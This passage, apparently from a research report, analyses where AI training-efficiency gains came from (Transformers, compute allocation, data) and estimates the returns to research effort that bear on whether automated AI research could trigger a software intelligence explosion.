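Each yearly rate in the previous section combines every software improvement into one number, so it can't show whether researchers kept finding better methods or kept getting more out of a few old ones. The difference matters for an AI improving itself on fixed hardware, because gains that depend on ever larger training runs would stop when the runs stopped growing.

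Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to separate the two in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which first appeared in November 2025. They started from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which implies that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then looked for the inventions that could together account for that gain.

### Removing one invention at a time

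They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component from a model and measure how much worse it does. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
| Optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
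| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| A newer way to encode the position of each word | 1.44 times |
| A newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 times |

Even these modest savings don't multiply when the components are combined. A "retro" Transformer with four older components needed only 1.33 times as much computation as the modern one, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.43 times. Replacing one part at a time therefore exaggerates each part's contribution. Gundlach and colleagues compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T.

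They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard type of network for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. At this small scale, all the changes together produced a 6.3-fold efficiency gain, or 7.9-fold in a revised analysis.

Gundlach and colleagues used published results for inventions that are hard to test in small models. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, gave a roughly twofold efficiency gain. Better ways of splitting text into tokens gave a smaller one. Papers that introduced a method usually reported larger gains than later papers that used it as a point of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the inventions they had not tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold. This put the total gain below 100-fold and left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

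### Two curves with different slopes

To find it, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, starting at 1.6 million parameters, and plotted loss against computation. They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

- **Transformer:** loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- **LSTM:** loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

C is the number of operations used in training. The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as computation grows. These formulas give the efficiency gain at any scale. With 10^15 operations, for example, the Transformer's reducible loss is 3.47. By the second formula, the LSTM needs 6.2 × 10^15 operations to reach the same loss, so the gain is about sixfold.

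| Transformer's computation | Reducible loss | LSTM's computation for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.47 | 6.2 × 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 2.26 | 3.7 × 10^18 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 1.47 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 220 |
| 10^21 | 0.96 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,300 |
| 10^23 | 0.63 | 7.9 × 10^26 | 7,900 |

Every hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by about six, although neither method changes. The last four rows are extrapolations, since the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations. Most other inventions don't follow this pattern. The retro Transformer's exponent, −0.089, is very close to the modern one's, so the same calculation gives only about a twofold gain at 10^23 operations.

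The other gain that grows with scale comes from Hoffmann's way of dividing computation between model size and data. Kaplan's mistaken advice wasted a larger share of computation as developers' computing budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula that implies correcting it cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations and 7 at 10^23. These factors are rough because the "formula" uses Hoffmann's published constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues had shown to be a poor fit. The Transformers in the scaling experiments had enough text from the start, so the gains in the table above already include this correction.

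### How close this comes to 22,000

At the scale of the largest training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain, leaving a factor of about three unexplained. The two changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, or 11.4 of the 12.8 doublings (89 per cent). For the largest runs of 2025, the total rises to 21,400-fold. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers that still followed Kaplan's advice accounts for a factor of 846, and correcting that advice accounts for a further factor of nearly 10.

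The close match with 22,000 is partly luck. The revised analysis puts the 2023 total at 3,360-fold, and that figure depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. If the difference were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the losses at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

The LSTM's slope could also be wrong. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, SGD looked much worse than newer optimisers for training Transformers until researchers found settings that made the difference small.

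### The rate depends on the comparison

Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with more computation. The model's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, even though the company has discovered nothing. Its efficiency stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer, assuming that the mixture-of-experts gain is the same at every scale. A measured rate of threefold a year is therefore compatible with very little invention, provided that the comparison is with an old enough method and training runs keep growing.

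Developers with small budgets gain much less. With computation held at 10^18 operations, the same inventions raise efficiency only 155-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* spreads this gain over 2017 to 2025, which gives an efficiency doubling every 13 months, compared with every 7 months for developers whose training runs kept growing. Most of this gain comes from the switch to Transformers, so the doubling time would be far longer without it.

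In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months. He compares this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Contestants can't change the data or use a much larger model. Their methods improved efficiency by about 1.6-fold a year, measured from GPT-2's release in 2019.

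The agreement is weaker than it looks, because for 2019 to 2023, the years both sources cover, the paper's method gives a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun gives 6.77-fold. Some speedrun tricks probably work only for that contest or that size of model, though Gundlach also suspects his paper missed some inventions.

The twofold figure for mixture-of-experts models may be too low for large training runs. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that the advantage of these models over ordinary Transformers grows with computation. Forethought cites estimates of a 7-fold advantage at 10^22 operations from that paper and a 20-fold advantage at 10^20 from another. If either is right, even more of the measured progress depended on larger training runs.

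### Replies from Ho and Byrnes

Anson Ho, whose 2024 estimate Gundlach and colleagues had set out to explain, accepted much of their argument in his February 2026 review for Epoch AI. He added his own reason to doubt that new algorithms explained the fast rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency rose tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He concluded that almost all existing estimates, including his own, had been misleading about where the gains came from.

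He didn't think scale explained everything, though. He objected to extrapolating from small experiments across five orders of magnitude, because how a gain grows with scale might change at larger scales. The paper's rate of 2.23-fold a year is also far below his guess of tenfold. He thought better data more easily explained why capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

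Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, went further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimated that, apart from the Transformer and the correction to Kaplan's advice, improvements to the core learning algorithm had raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He called Ho's eight-month halving time mostly "a weird artifact" of the method, because a one-time switch to Transformers would keep counting as new progress for as long as models grew.

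One commenter doubted that Ho's method would lead to this mistake. The 2024 data include models of many sizes from each year after 2018, so if newer models had been no better than older ones trained with the same computation, the equation should have shown no progress. That is right in principle, but the commenter acknowledged that later models also tend to be larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

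Another commenter complained that the paper had tested only six innovations when the field had produced over forty, including an optimiser called Muon that by itself roughly doubles efficiency. A member of the paper's team replied that many of the important ones fell outside the study period, which ended in mid-2023.

Byrnes also checked his account against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggested that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6-fold, better algorithms 5-fold, better use of the chips 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

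### Is it mostly better data?

Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that most "algorithmic" progress really comes from better data. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages. They now use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks the new model is meant to do. They also spend heavily on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue. This spending shows that developers value better data, but it doesn't show how much computation the data saves.

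Better training data can explain the higher estimates of software progress more easily than the 22,000-fold figure that Gundlach and colleagues examined. That figure is based on how well models predict a fixed body of text, such as Wikipedia articles. Byrnes pointed out that better data helps only slightly with this but can help a lot on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and the higher estimates use benchmarks.

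The direct test is to train old methods on new data and new methods on old data. Later in 2026, *pretraining progress is mostly data* reported such an experiment. The researchers chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

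Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced computation 12-fold, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it 3.7-fold. These are yearly gains of 1.51-fold for data and 1.24-fold for models. As in the ablations, the gains did not multiply. Their product is 44-fold, but the combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

The result supports Millidge for small models and simple questions, but it depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than an older set of web pages. Its extra material was probably of little use for everyday multiple-choice questions, and it might have beaten the web pages on a programming test. The experiment also left out synthetic data, which may be one of the most important recent changes.

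Selecting training data carefully may help less as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The strictest kept only 2.1 per cent of the text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Large models also gained from extra pages whose words were in random order.

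Mohri and colleagues predict that training on an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens could beat training on data selected by a standard filter from about 10^30 operations. Forethought puts today's largest training runs at about 10^26, so filtering should still help for some time. But its advantage shrinks with scale, while the Transformer's grows. The small-scale result of 12-fold against 3.7-fold therefore probably overstates how much data matters in the largest models.

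Gundlach also doubts that data quality explains most of the progress. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens of modern educational text, while the original had apparently used 100 billion. But the original was probably trained on the same pages about ten times, and its developers did not yet know the best balance between model size and data. After allowing for both, Gundlach guesses that better data quality alone accounts for a twofold to fourfold saving. He finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics.

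### What an AI could improve on fixed hardware

If most past gains depended on scale, forecasts of a software intelligence explosion have probably been too aggressive. They attribute the historical rate of software progress to research effort and assume that AI researchers could sustain it without more computation. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what would follow if algorithms had improved only half as fast with training compute held constant. That would halve the estimate of r, the returns to research effort. An r of 1.2 would become 0.6, well below the threshold for acceleration.

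Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before he looked into this, although his higher estimate of software progress is a reason to think it more likely. He still gives about a 15 per cent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

One can also argue that scale-dependence makes an explosion more likely. According to the fitted curves, replacing an LSTM with a Transformer improves efficiency about 90-fold at 10^18 operations but 7,900-fold at 10^23. An AI that discovered an equally large improvement while running on a modern data centre would get the 7,900-fold gain at once. Forethought adds that larger computers may make new kinds of algorithm worth using, so past discoveries are a poor guide to how many remain. But nobody knows whether another improvement like the Transformer exists. Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, since human researchers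 have not already found them.

Byrnes draws a different conclusion from the small number of important algorithms. He thinks researchers usually get close to the best performance a given approach allows fairly quickly, and that a future approach to AI may need much less data and computation than language models. If he is right about both, slow algorithmic progress within today's approach doesn't rule out a sudden rise under the next one. He doesn't regard the history of language models as strong evidence for this.

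If better data is the main source of progress, automated researchers may have more ways to improve AI. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. These experiments use computing power but don't require ever larger training runs. However, most of the datasets in that study were different selections from the same web archive, and selecting from it more carefully can bring only limited gains.

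Forethought expects progress to become harder once data reaches the quality of the best human work. Until then, developers can pay experts for demonstrations or turn existing software into training exercises. Beyond that level, AI systems would have to create better examples than any person has produced, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought argues that this would slow every later step by about the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate from a slower start. That conclusion depends on the slowdown staying constant. If each further improvement in data takes more work than the last, r is lower, and progress may not accelerate at all.

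None of these experiments measured reinforcement learning, the source of much of the recent improvement. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably also grow with scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward success, and small models often never do. Nobody has published a curve for reinforcement learning like the ones for LSTMs and Transformers.

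## Does software progress keep pace with the research effort behind it?

The returns to research effort, r, depend on both how fast software improved, which the last two sections covered, and how fast research effort grew. In the simple model, if r is above 1, progress would keep speeding up once AI did all the research. Researchers have now compared progress with growth in research effort for computer chips, the American economy, a chess engine and several kinds of AI software.

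### Chips and the American economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues described growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one contributes. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled every two years for nearly half a century, a continuous growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. But each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s.

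An 18-fold rise in research over some 43 years is about 7 per cent a year, so r is 35 ÷ 7, or about 5. An early draft of the paper put the rise at over 75-fold, about 10 per cent a year, which gives an r of 3.5. Chip density grew at the same rate in both versions, so the difference in r comes from how the economists counted research.

Either figure supports what Yudkowsky wrote about Intel in 2013, that its processors improved at a faster exponential rate than its investment in them. Ideas for chips did get harder to find, but slowly. If λ is 1, an r of 5 means β is only 0.2. In his calculation, the researchers run on their own chips, and adding that much difficulty lengthens the time to infinite speed from 36 months to about 42. The calculation still assumes that better chips need only thought, although each generation also needs new factories. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause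 a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson cite similar values of r from Davidson's earlier work, about 7 for computing hardware over its history and 5 for graphics processors from 2006 to 2022, though both may be somewhat too high.

For the American economy as a whole, r looks very different. Total factor productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research inputs grew by 5.15 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues got about 0.32, using a slightly different method and assuming that λ is 1.

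Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones equation to the same data and got 0.25, but they also found little evidence in the data that research affected productivity. The two series rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 66 yearly observations were worth only about three independent ones for separating λ from β. An equation in which research had no effect fitted nearly as well (p = 0.13). It is still reasonable to believe that researchers contribute to productivity, though these data don't establish it. If researchers do contribute, r for the economy is low.

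A low r for the economy also doesn't rule out accelerating growth, because machines can build more machines. Erdil and colleagues model output as A × K^α, where K is the stock of machines. Part of the output becomes new machines, and the machines do the research. Growth accelerates in this model if r + α is above 1, so an r of 0.25 is enough when α is 0.8. The stricter threshold of r = 1 applies when hardware is fixed and only software can improve.

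### The Stockfish record

Yudkowsky wanted a causal model of chess programs, and Erdil and colleagues came close to building one for Stockfish, using data that start in 2013. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the Stockfish result more weight than results for other software because the Stockfish data are the best available.

The output side starts from Elo ratings, which the project estimates whenever it updates the engine. To turn a rating gain into an efficiency gain, Erdil and colleagues used the project's own measurements of how many points a faster computer adds:

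efficiency factor = e^(rating gain ÷ 143)

By this formula, a 99-point gain from one version to the next is equivalent to doubling the computer's speed, and a 198-point gain is equivalent to quadrupling it. This gave 255 measurements of efficiency.

They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where the project tries out proposed changes by having the new version play the old one. This measure has a big advantage over a count of developers, because it is available for every day and rose and fell enough to separate λ from β.

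They then looked for the values of λ and β that made the observed record most probable. Efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions, so the equation had to allow for occasional sudden gains as well as small fluctuations.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ, how much extra effort helps | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| β, how fast improvements get harder | 0.48 | 0.07 |
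| r = λ/β | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The estimate of r is only a little more than one standard error below 1, so the data do not rule out an r above 1. They do show that effort mattered (p = 0.004), which the data for the American economy did not. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the first 80 per cent of the record, it gave the remaining 20 per cent about 16 times the probability that an equation without effort did. They call this weaker evidence than they would like. People may also run more tests when chess programming looks promising, in which case some of the progress that seems to come from testing has another cause.

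Dividing the average growth rates gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83, because efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. This shortcut is valid only if both have settled into steady growth, and according to the fitted equation Stockfish had not. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. The observed 55 per cent would then reflect easier gains that were running out.

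The figure of 0.83 also depends on the conversion from Elo points. If a doubling of speed were worth fewer points, the same rating gains would count as more doublings, and r would rise in proportion. Katja Grace's sources in 2013 gave values of 60 and about 77 points per doubling, which would make r for Stockfish about 1.4 and 1.1 respectively. Those values come from older programs, so the project's own figure is the better choice, but a different conversion could move the estimate across the threshold.

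A Fishtest run requires both a developer's idea and computing time. If AI systems proposed a hundred times as many changes without any more computers to test them on, the number of completed tests would not rise a hundredfold. The Stockfish result therefore measures the combined return on ideas and experiments.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of the four other fields of software. They used these rates to update broad starting assumptions, under which r had a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5. To estimate research effort, they counted the people who had published papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of research publications.

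| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval | Growth rates divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, but the highest, for SAT solvers, has the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers from a statement in an abstract, not from a measurement of speed. Fichte and colleagues had written there that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time of Moore's law.

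The medians are also close to what simple division gives, especially for vision and reinforcement learning. This is partly because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions that made steady growth in both effort and efficiency the typical case. The assumption of steady growth was wrong for Stockfish, and one growth rate per field is not enough to test it.

The model of self-improvement requires a measure of running efficiency, but the vision figure measures training efficiency and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs.

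Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. They took the median improvement of 28 per cent a year that Sherry and Thompson had found for very large problems. Dividing this by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 per cent a year since 1970, would make r about 4. They warned readers to treat this estimate with particular caution. It depends heavily on the choice of problem size. For problems of size 1,000, the median improvement is 6 per cent a year, which would make r about 0.9.

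### Language models

In their November 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. First they applied the method of the 2024 survey, measuring effort by the number of papers on language processing and deep learning. The central estimate was higher than those for vision and reinforcement learning, and the whole 90 per cent interval lay above 1.

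Ho and Whitfill had little confidence in this result, because papers are a poor measure of work that increasingly happens inside companies that publish little. The fits also tend to put λ above 1, which would mean doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. That is hard to believe, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill hoped that the ratio of λ to β might still be about right even if the separate values were not.

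Their second estimate uses OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. All rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means growth by a factor of e^1.1, or about three, each year.

1. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew at a rate of 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year.
2. Its staff grew at a rate of 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year.
3. Computing power received a weight of 0.67 and labour 0.33, based on their shares of the research budget. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research computing and $700 million on salaries. That puts computing at 59 per cent, and a more detailed calculation puts it at about 75 per cent.
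4. Total effort therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15.
5. The efficiency of training language models grew at about 1.1, so r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.96.

Changing the weights barely affects r, which is 0.99 with computing power weighted at 59 per cent and 0.93 at 75 per cent. The assumed rate of software progress affects it much more. Ho's best guess three months later was that efficiency rises tenfold a year, a continuous rate of 2.3, which would double r to 2. His 80 per cent interval, from twofold to fiftyfold, gives an r between 0.6 and 3.4. At the 1.58-fold yearly gain that Hans Gundlach calculated for training runs of a fixed size, r would be only 0.4. The disagreement over the speed of software progress is enough by itself to leave the sign of the feedback undecided.

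This second estimate also divides one growth rate by another, the method that overstated r threefold for Stockfish. It covers a period in which computing power and staff both grew. If computing power stopped growing, only labour, which makes up a third of research effort, could increase in response to better AI. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for this would put all their estimates below 1.

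### Forethought's adjustments

Eth and Davidson considered the computer vision estimate of r, 1.4, the most relevant. They argued that it leaves out improvements made after training and abilities that older systems lacked, and that including each might double the estimate. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for constant hardware.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave each adjustment its own number.

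| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware on which to find algorithms | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

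Each adjustment, up or down, is larger than the gap between the final estimate and the threshold. The first adjustment is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. The third is a judgement not based on any calculation.

The factor of 9/16 is Epoch AI's doubling time for image recognition, 9 months, divided by OpenAI's, 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to growing hardware. But OpenAI used AlexNet's accuracy as its target, and easy targets like that also make progress look slower, so hardware may not explain all of the difference.

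Davidson and Houlden represented their uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is 1.2 divided and multiplied by three. They spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of r, so 58 per cent of it lies above 1. They rounded this figure when they wrote that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate. The figure depends on the median and width they chose, and a different starting value would change it. The same steps applied to Stockfish's 0.83 give about 0.7, although not all of them suit a chess engine.

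They also considered the case where software improvements make AI cheaper to run but not more capable. Gains in training efficiency carry over only partly to running costs, which lowers the estimate from 1.4 to about 1. Other techniques, such as training a small model to copy a large one, raise it to between 1 and 2.

At Forethought's median values, r is 1.2 and extra researchers working in parallel are assumed to help rather little, so each doubling of software takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. The model also lowers r steadily as software approaches its limits, and r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way there. Most of the acceleration comes from a separate assumption that software progress becomes about eight times faster as soon as AI can do all the research. With all these inputs, Forethought estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that at least three years of AI progress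 will be compressed into one, and about 20 per cent for ten years, though it has little faith in the specific numbers.

### Whose effort counts

Any count of research effort misses ideas borrowed from outside the group it covers. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and came from work on computer vision. Counting papers on language or OpenAI's staff would leave out that work.

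Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth of total effort and raise r. If total effort had grown only half as fast as OpenAI's inputs, the estimate of 0.96 would become 1.9. Ho and Whitfill also considered that outside ideas may contribute little to leading models, because nobody knows whether they work at that scale until a company tries them. That would be a reason to leave academic work out.

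Counting people also leaves out their equipment. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) built a measure of research capital for the United States and found that both this capital and researchers are essential to producing ideas. If laboratories' equipment or computing power grew faster than their staff, a head count understates the growth in effort and overstates r. For OpenAI, staff grew at 0.85 and the combined inputs at 1.15, so the same calculation with staff alone would give an r of 1.3 instead of 0.96.

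Measuring research by money or patents brings other problems. Bloom and colleagues adjusted research spending for wages by dividing it by the earnings of college-educated men. But a graduate in 1949 was a different kind of worker from a graduate in 2015, and the last researcher a growing field hires may be less productive than the average one. Patent counts can change because the law changes. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older estimates by economists, many of them based on patents. The exponent on research effort ranges from 0.1 to 0.85, and the exponent on existing knowledge from 0.02 to 1.44. An exponent on existing knowledge above 1 would mean that ideas get easier to find as knowledge accumulates.

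Better statistical methods cannot fix most of these problems, because outside chess the data on software efficiency are too sparse to show which measure of effort fits best. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had to assume that efficiency had grown at a constant rate, even though reasoning models may have sped up that growth.

### From a few per cent a year to a 900-fold jump

The Jones equation was first used for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year. OpenAI's inputs grew far faster, about threefold a year. Full automation would be even more abrupt. Davidson and Houlden define it as replacing every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which would increase research labour 900-fold.

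If we treat this as a simple increase in effort, the equation multiplies the pace of progress by 900^λ. Progress becomes about 14 times faster with the λ of 0.39 from Stockfish, and about 15,000 times faster with the median λ of 1.41 from computer vision. Both values come from the same survey, and computer vision is the field whose r Forethought used as its starting point. Davidson and Houlden avoided this dependence on λ by setting the initial speed-up separately, at between 2 and 32, based mainly on surveys of AI researchers and their own calculations.

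The equation has no limit on how much research people or machines can usefully do at once. With enough researchers, it allows any amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers must wait for experiments to finish and often need one discovery before they can look for the next. Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra effort can achieve. This is more realistic but harder to estimate, and the existing data are already too sparse to estimate the simpler equation well.

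## Can more research labour make up for a shortage of computing power?

By Forethought's definition, an AI company that fully automated its research would have 900 times as much research labour but the same number of computers. Testing a new training method usually means training a model with it, which requires computing power. The value of automation therefore depends on how much more the company can achieve with the extra labour but no extra computers.

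In his 2013 ranking of cognitive investments, Yudkowsky put extra minds below faster ones. He illustrated how poorly human effort adds up with a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. But AI researchers, unlike chess players, also need to run experiments.

### The elasticity of substitution

A delivery company can replace petrol vans with electric ones, but not with more drivers, because a second driver in the same van delivers nothing extra. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. For vans and drivers, σ is close to 0. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, and a company responds by using 2 per cent more computing per researcher,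 σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu put this into the Jones equation by replacing research effort with a combination of research computing power, K, and labour, L. If the two have equal weight, the formula is:

effort = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows what happens when K stays at 1 and L rises from 1. The last column is for the case where AI does all the research.

| σ | Effort with twice the labour | Effort with 900 times the labour | Progress keeps accelerating if |
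|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | improvements get easier to find |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | improvements get easier to find |
| 1 | 1.41 | 30 | r is above 2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | about 300 | r is above 1 |
| Infinite | 1.5 | 450 | r is above 1 |

When σ is below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then also be enough to cause an explosion.

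### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies had responded to changing prices. Their records run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. This gave them 27 yearly observations, although the years they list add up to 25. For each company and year, they compared research computing per employee with the average wage divided by the price of computing. The more strongly the first ratio follows the second, the higher σ is.

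Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and labour's share of companies' budgets fell. That share would have grown if companies had been unable to replace labour with computing. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when calculated by simulation. On this estimate, labour and computing replace each other easily, so more labour could make up for a shortage of computing power.

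That calculation assumes that a researcher needs no more computing power when the company's models get bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models as the input. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper while the largest training run becomes 1,000 times bigger, a full-scale experiment costs 100 times as much. In the data, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which suggests that they could not use labour instead. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

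### Why the data could not decide

Whitfill and Wu had reasons to doubt both versions. The one based on computing power uses better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely. In every robustness test they tried, labour and computing were still substitutes in one version and complements in the other.

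The weakest data are those on research computing. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year: experiments took 90 per cent of research and development computing and final training runs took 10 per cent. The two estimates may use different definitions of experiments. An error in the ratio would not affect σ if it were the same factor every year, but it would if the true ratio changed over time.

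The fixed ratio weakens the version based on experiments most, because it makes the number of full-scale experiments constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that for this reason the estimate "could be badly wrong". The ratio also puts the same training figure on both sides of their equation, which helps to explain why the equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation.

This version treats extra staff as useless without more full-scale experiments. Taken literally, it also has the odd implication that research effort did not grow over the decade if companies could run no more of these experiments in 2024 than in 2014. Yet algorithms kept improving. If they improved at a steady rate, the Jones equation implies that improvements had not become harder to find (β = 0). Progress would then continue at the same pace on fixed hardware.

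Both versions have other problems. The staff numbers include people who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the model treats all researchers as equally good. Much of the variation also comes from companies steadily increasing their training compute, which makes the effect of prices hard to isolate.

### Dividing r by three

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the value between these two extremes in their November 2025 article for Epoch AI. When σ is exactly 1, economists call the formula Cobb–Douglas, and each input has a constant weight. Ho and Whitfill gave computing a weight of two thirds, based on OpenAI's spending:

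effort = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

If computing power stays fixed and labour doubles, effort rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Doubling effort therefore takes eight times as much labour. The same exponent of one third multiplies r in the condition for acceleration.

Dividing the estimates by three is enough to reverse the conclusion. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. After the division, they lie between 0.4 and 0.63. The upper ends of the 90 per cent intervals fall to 0.70, 0.90 and 1.07, so only the top of the range for language models stays above the threshold. The estimate based on OpenAI's own inputs falls from 0.96 to 0.32.

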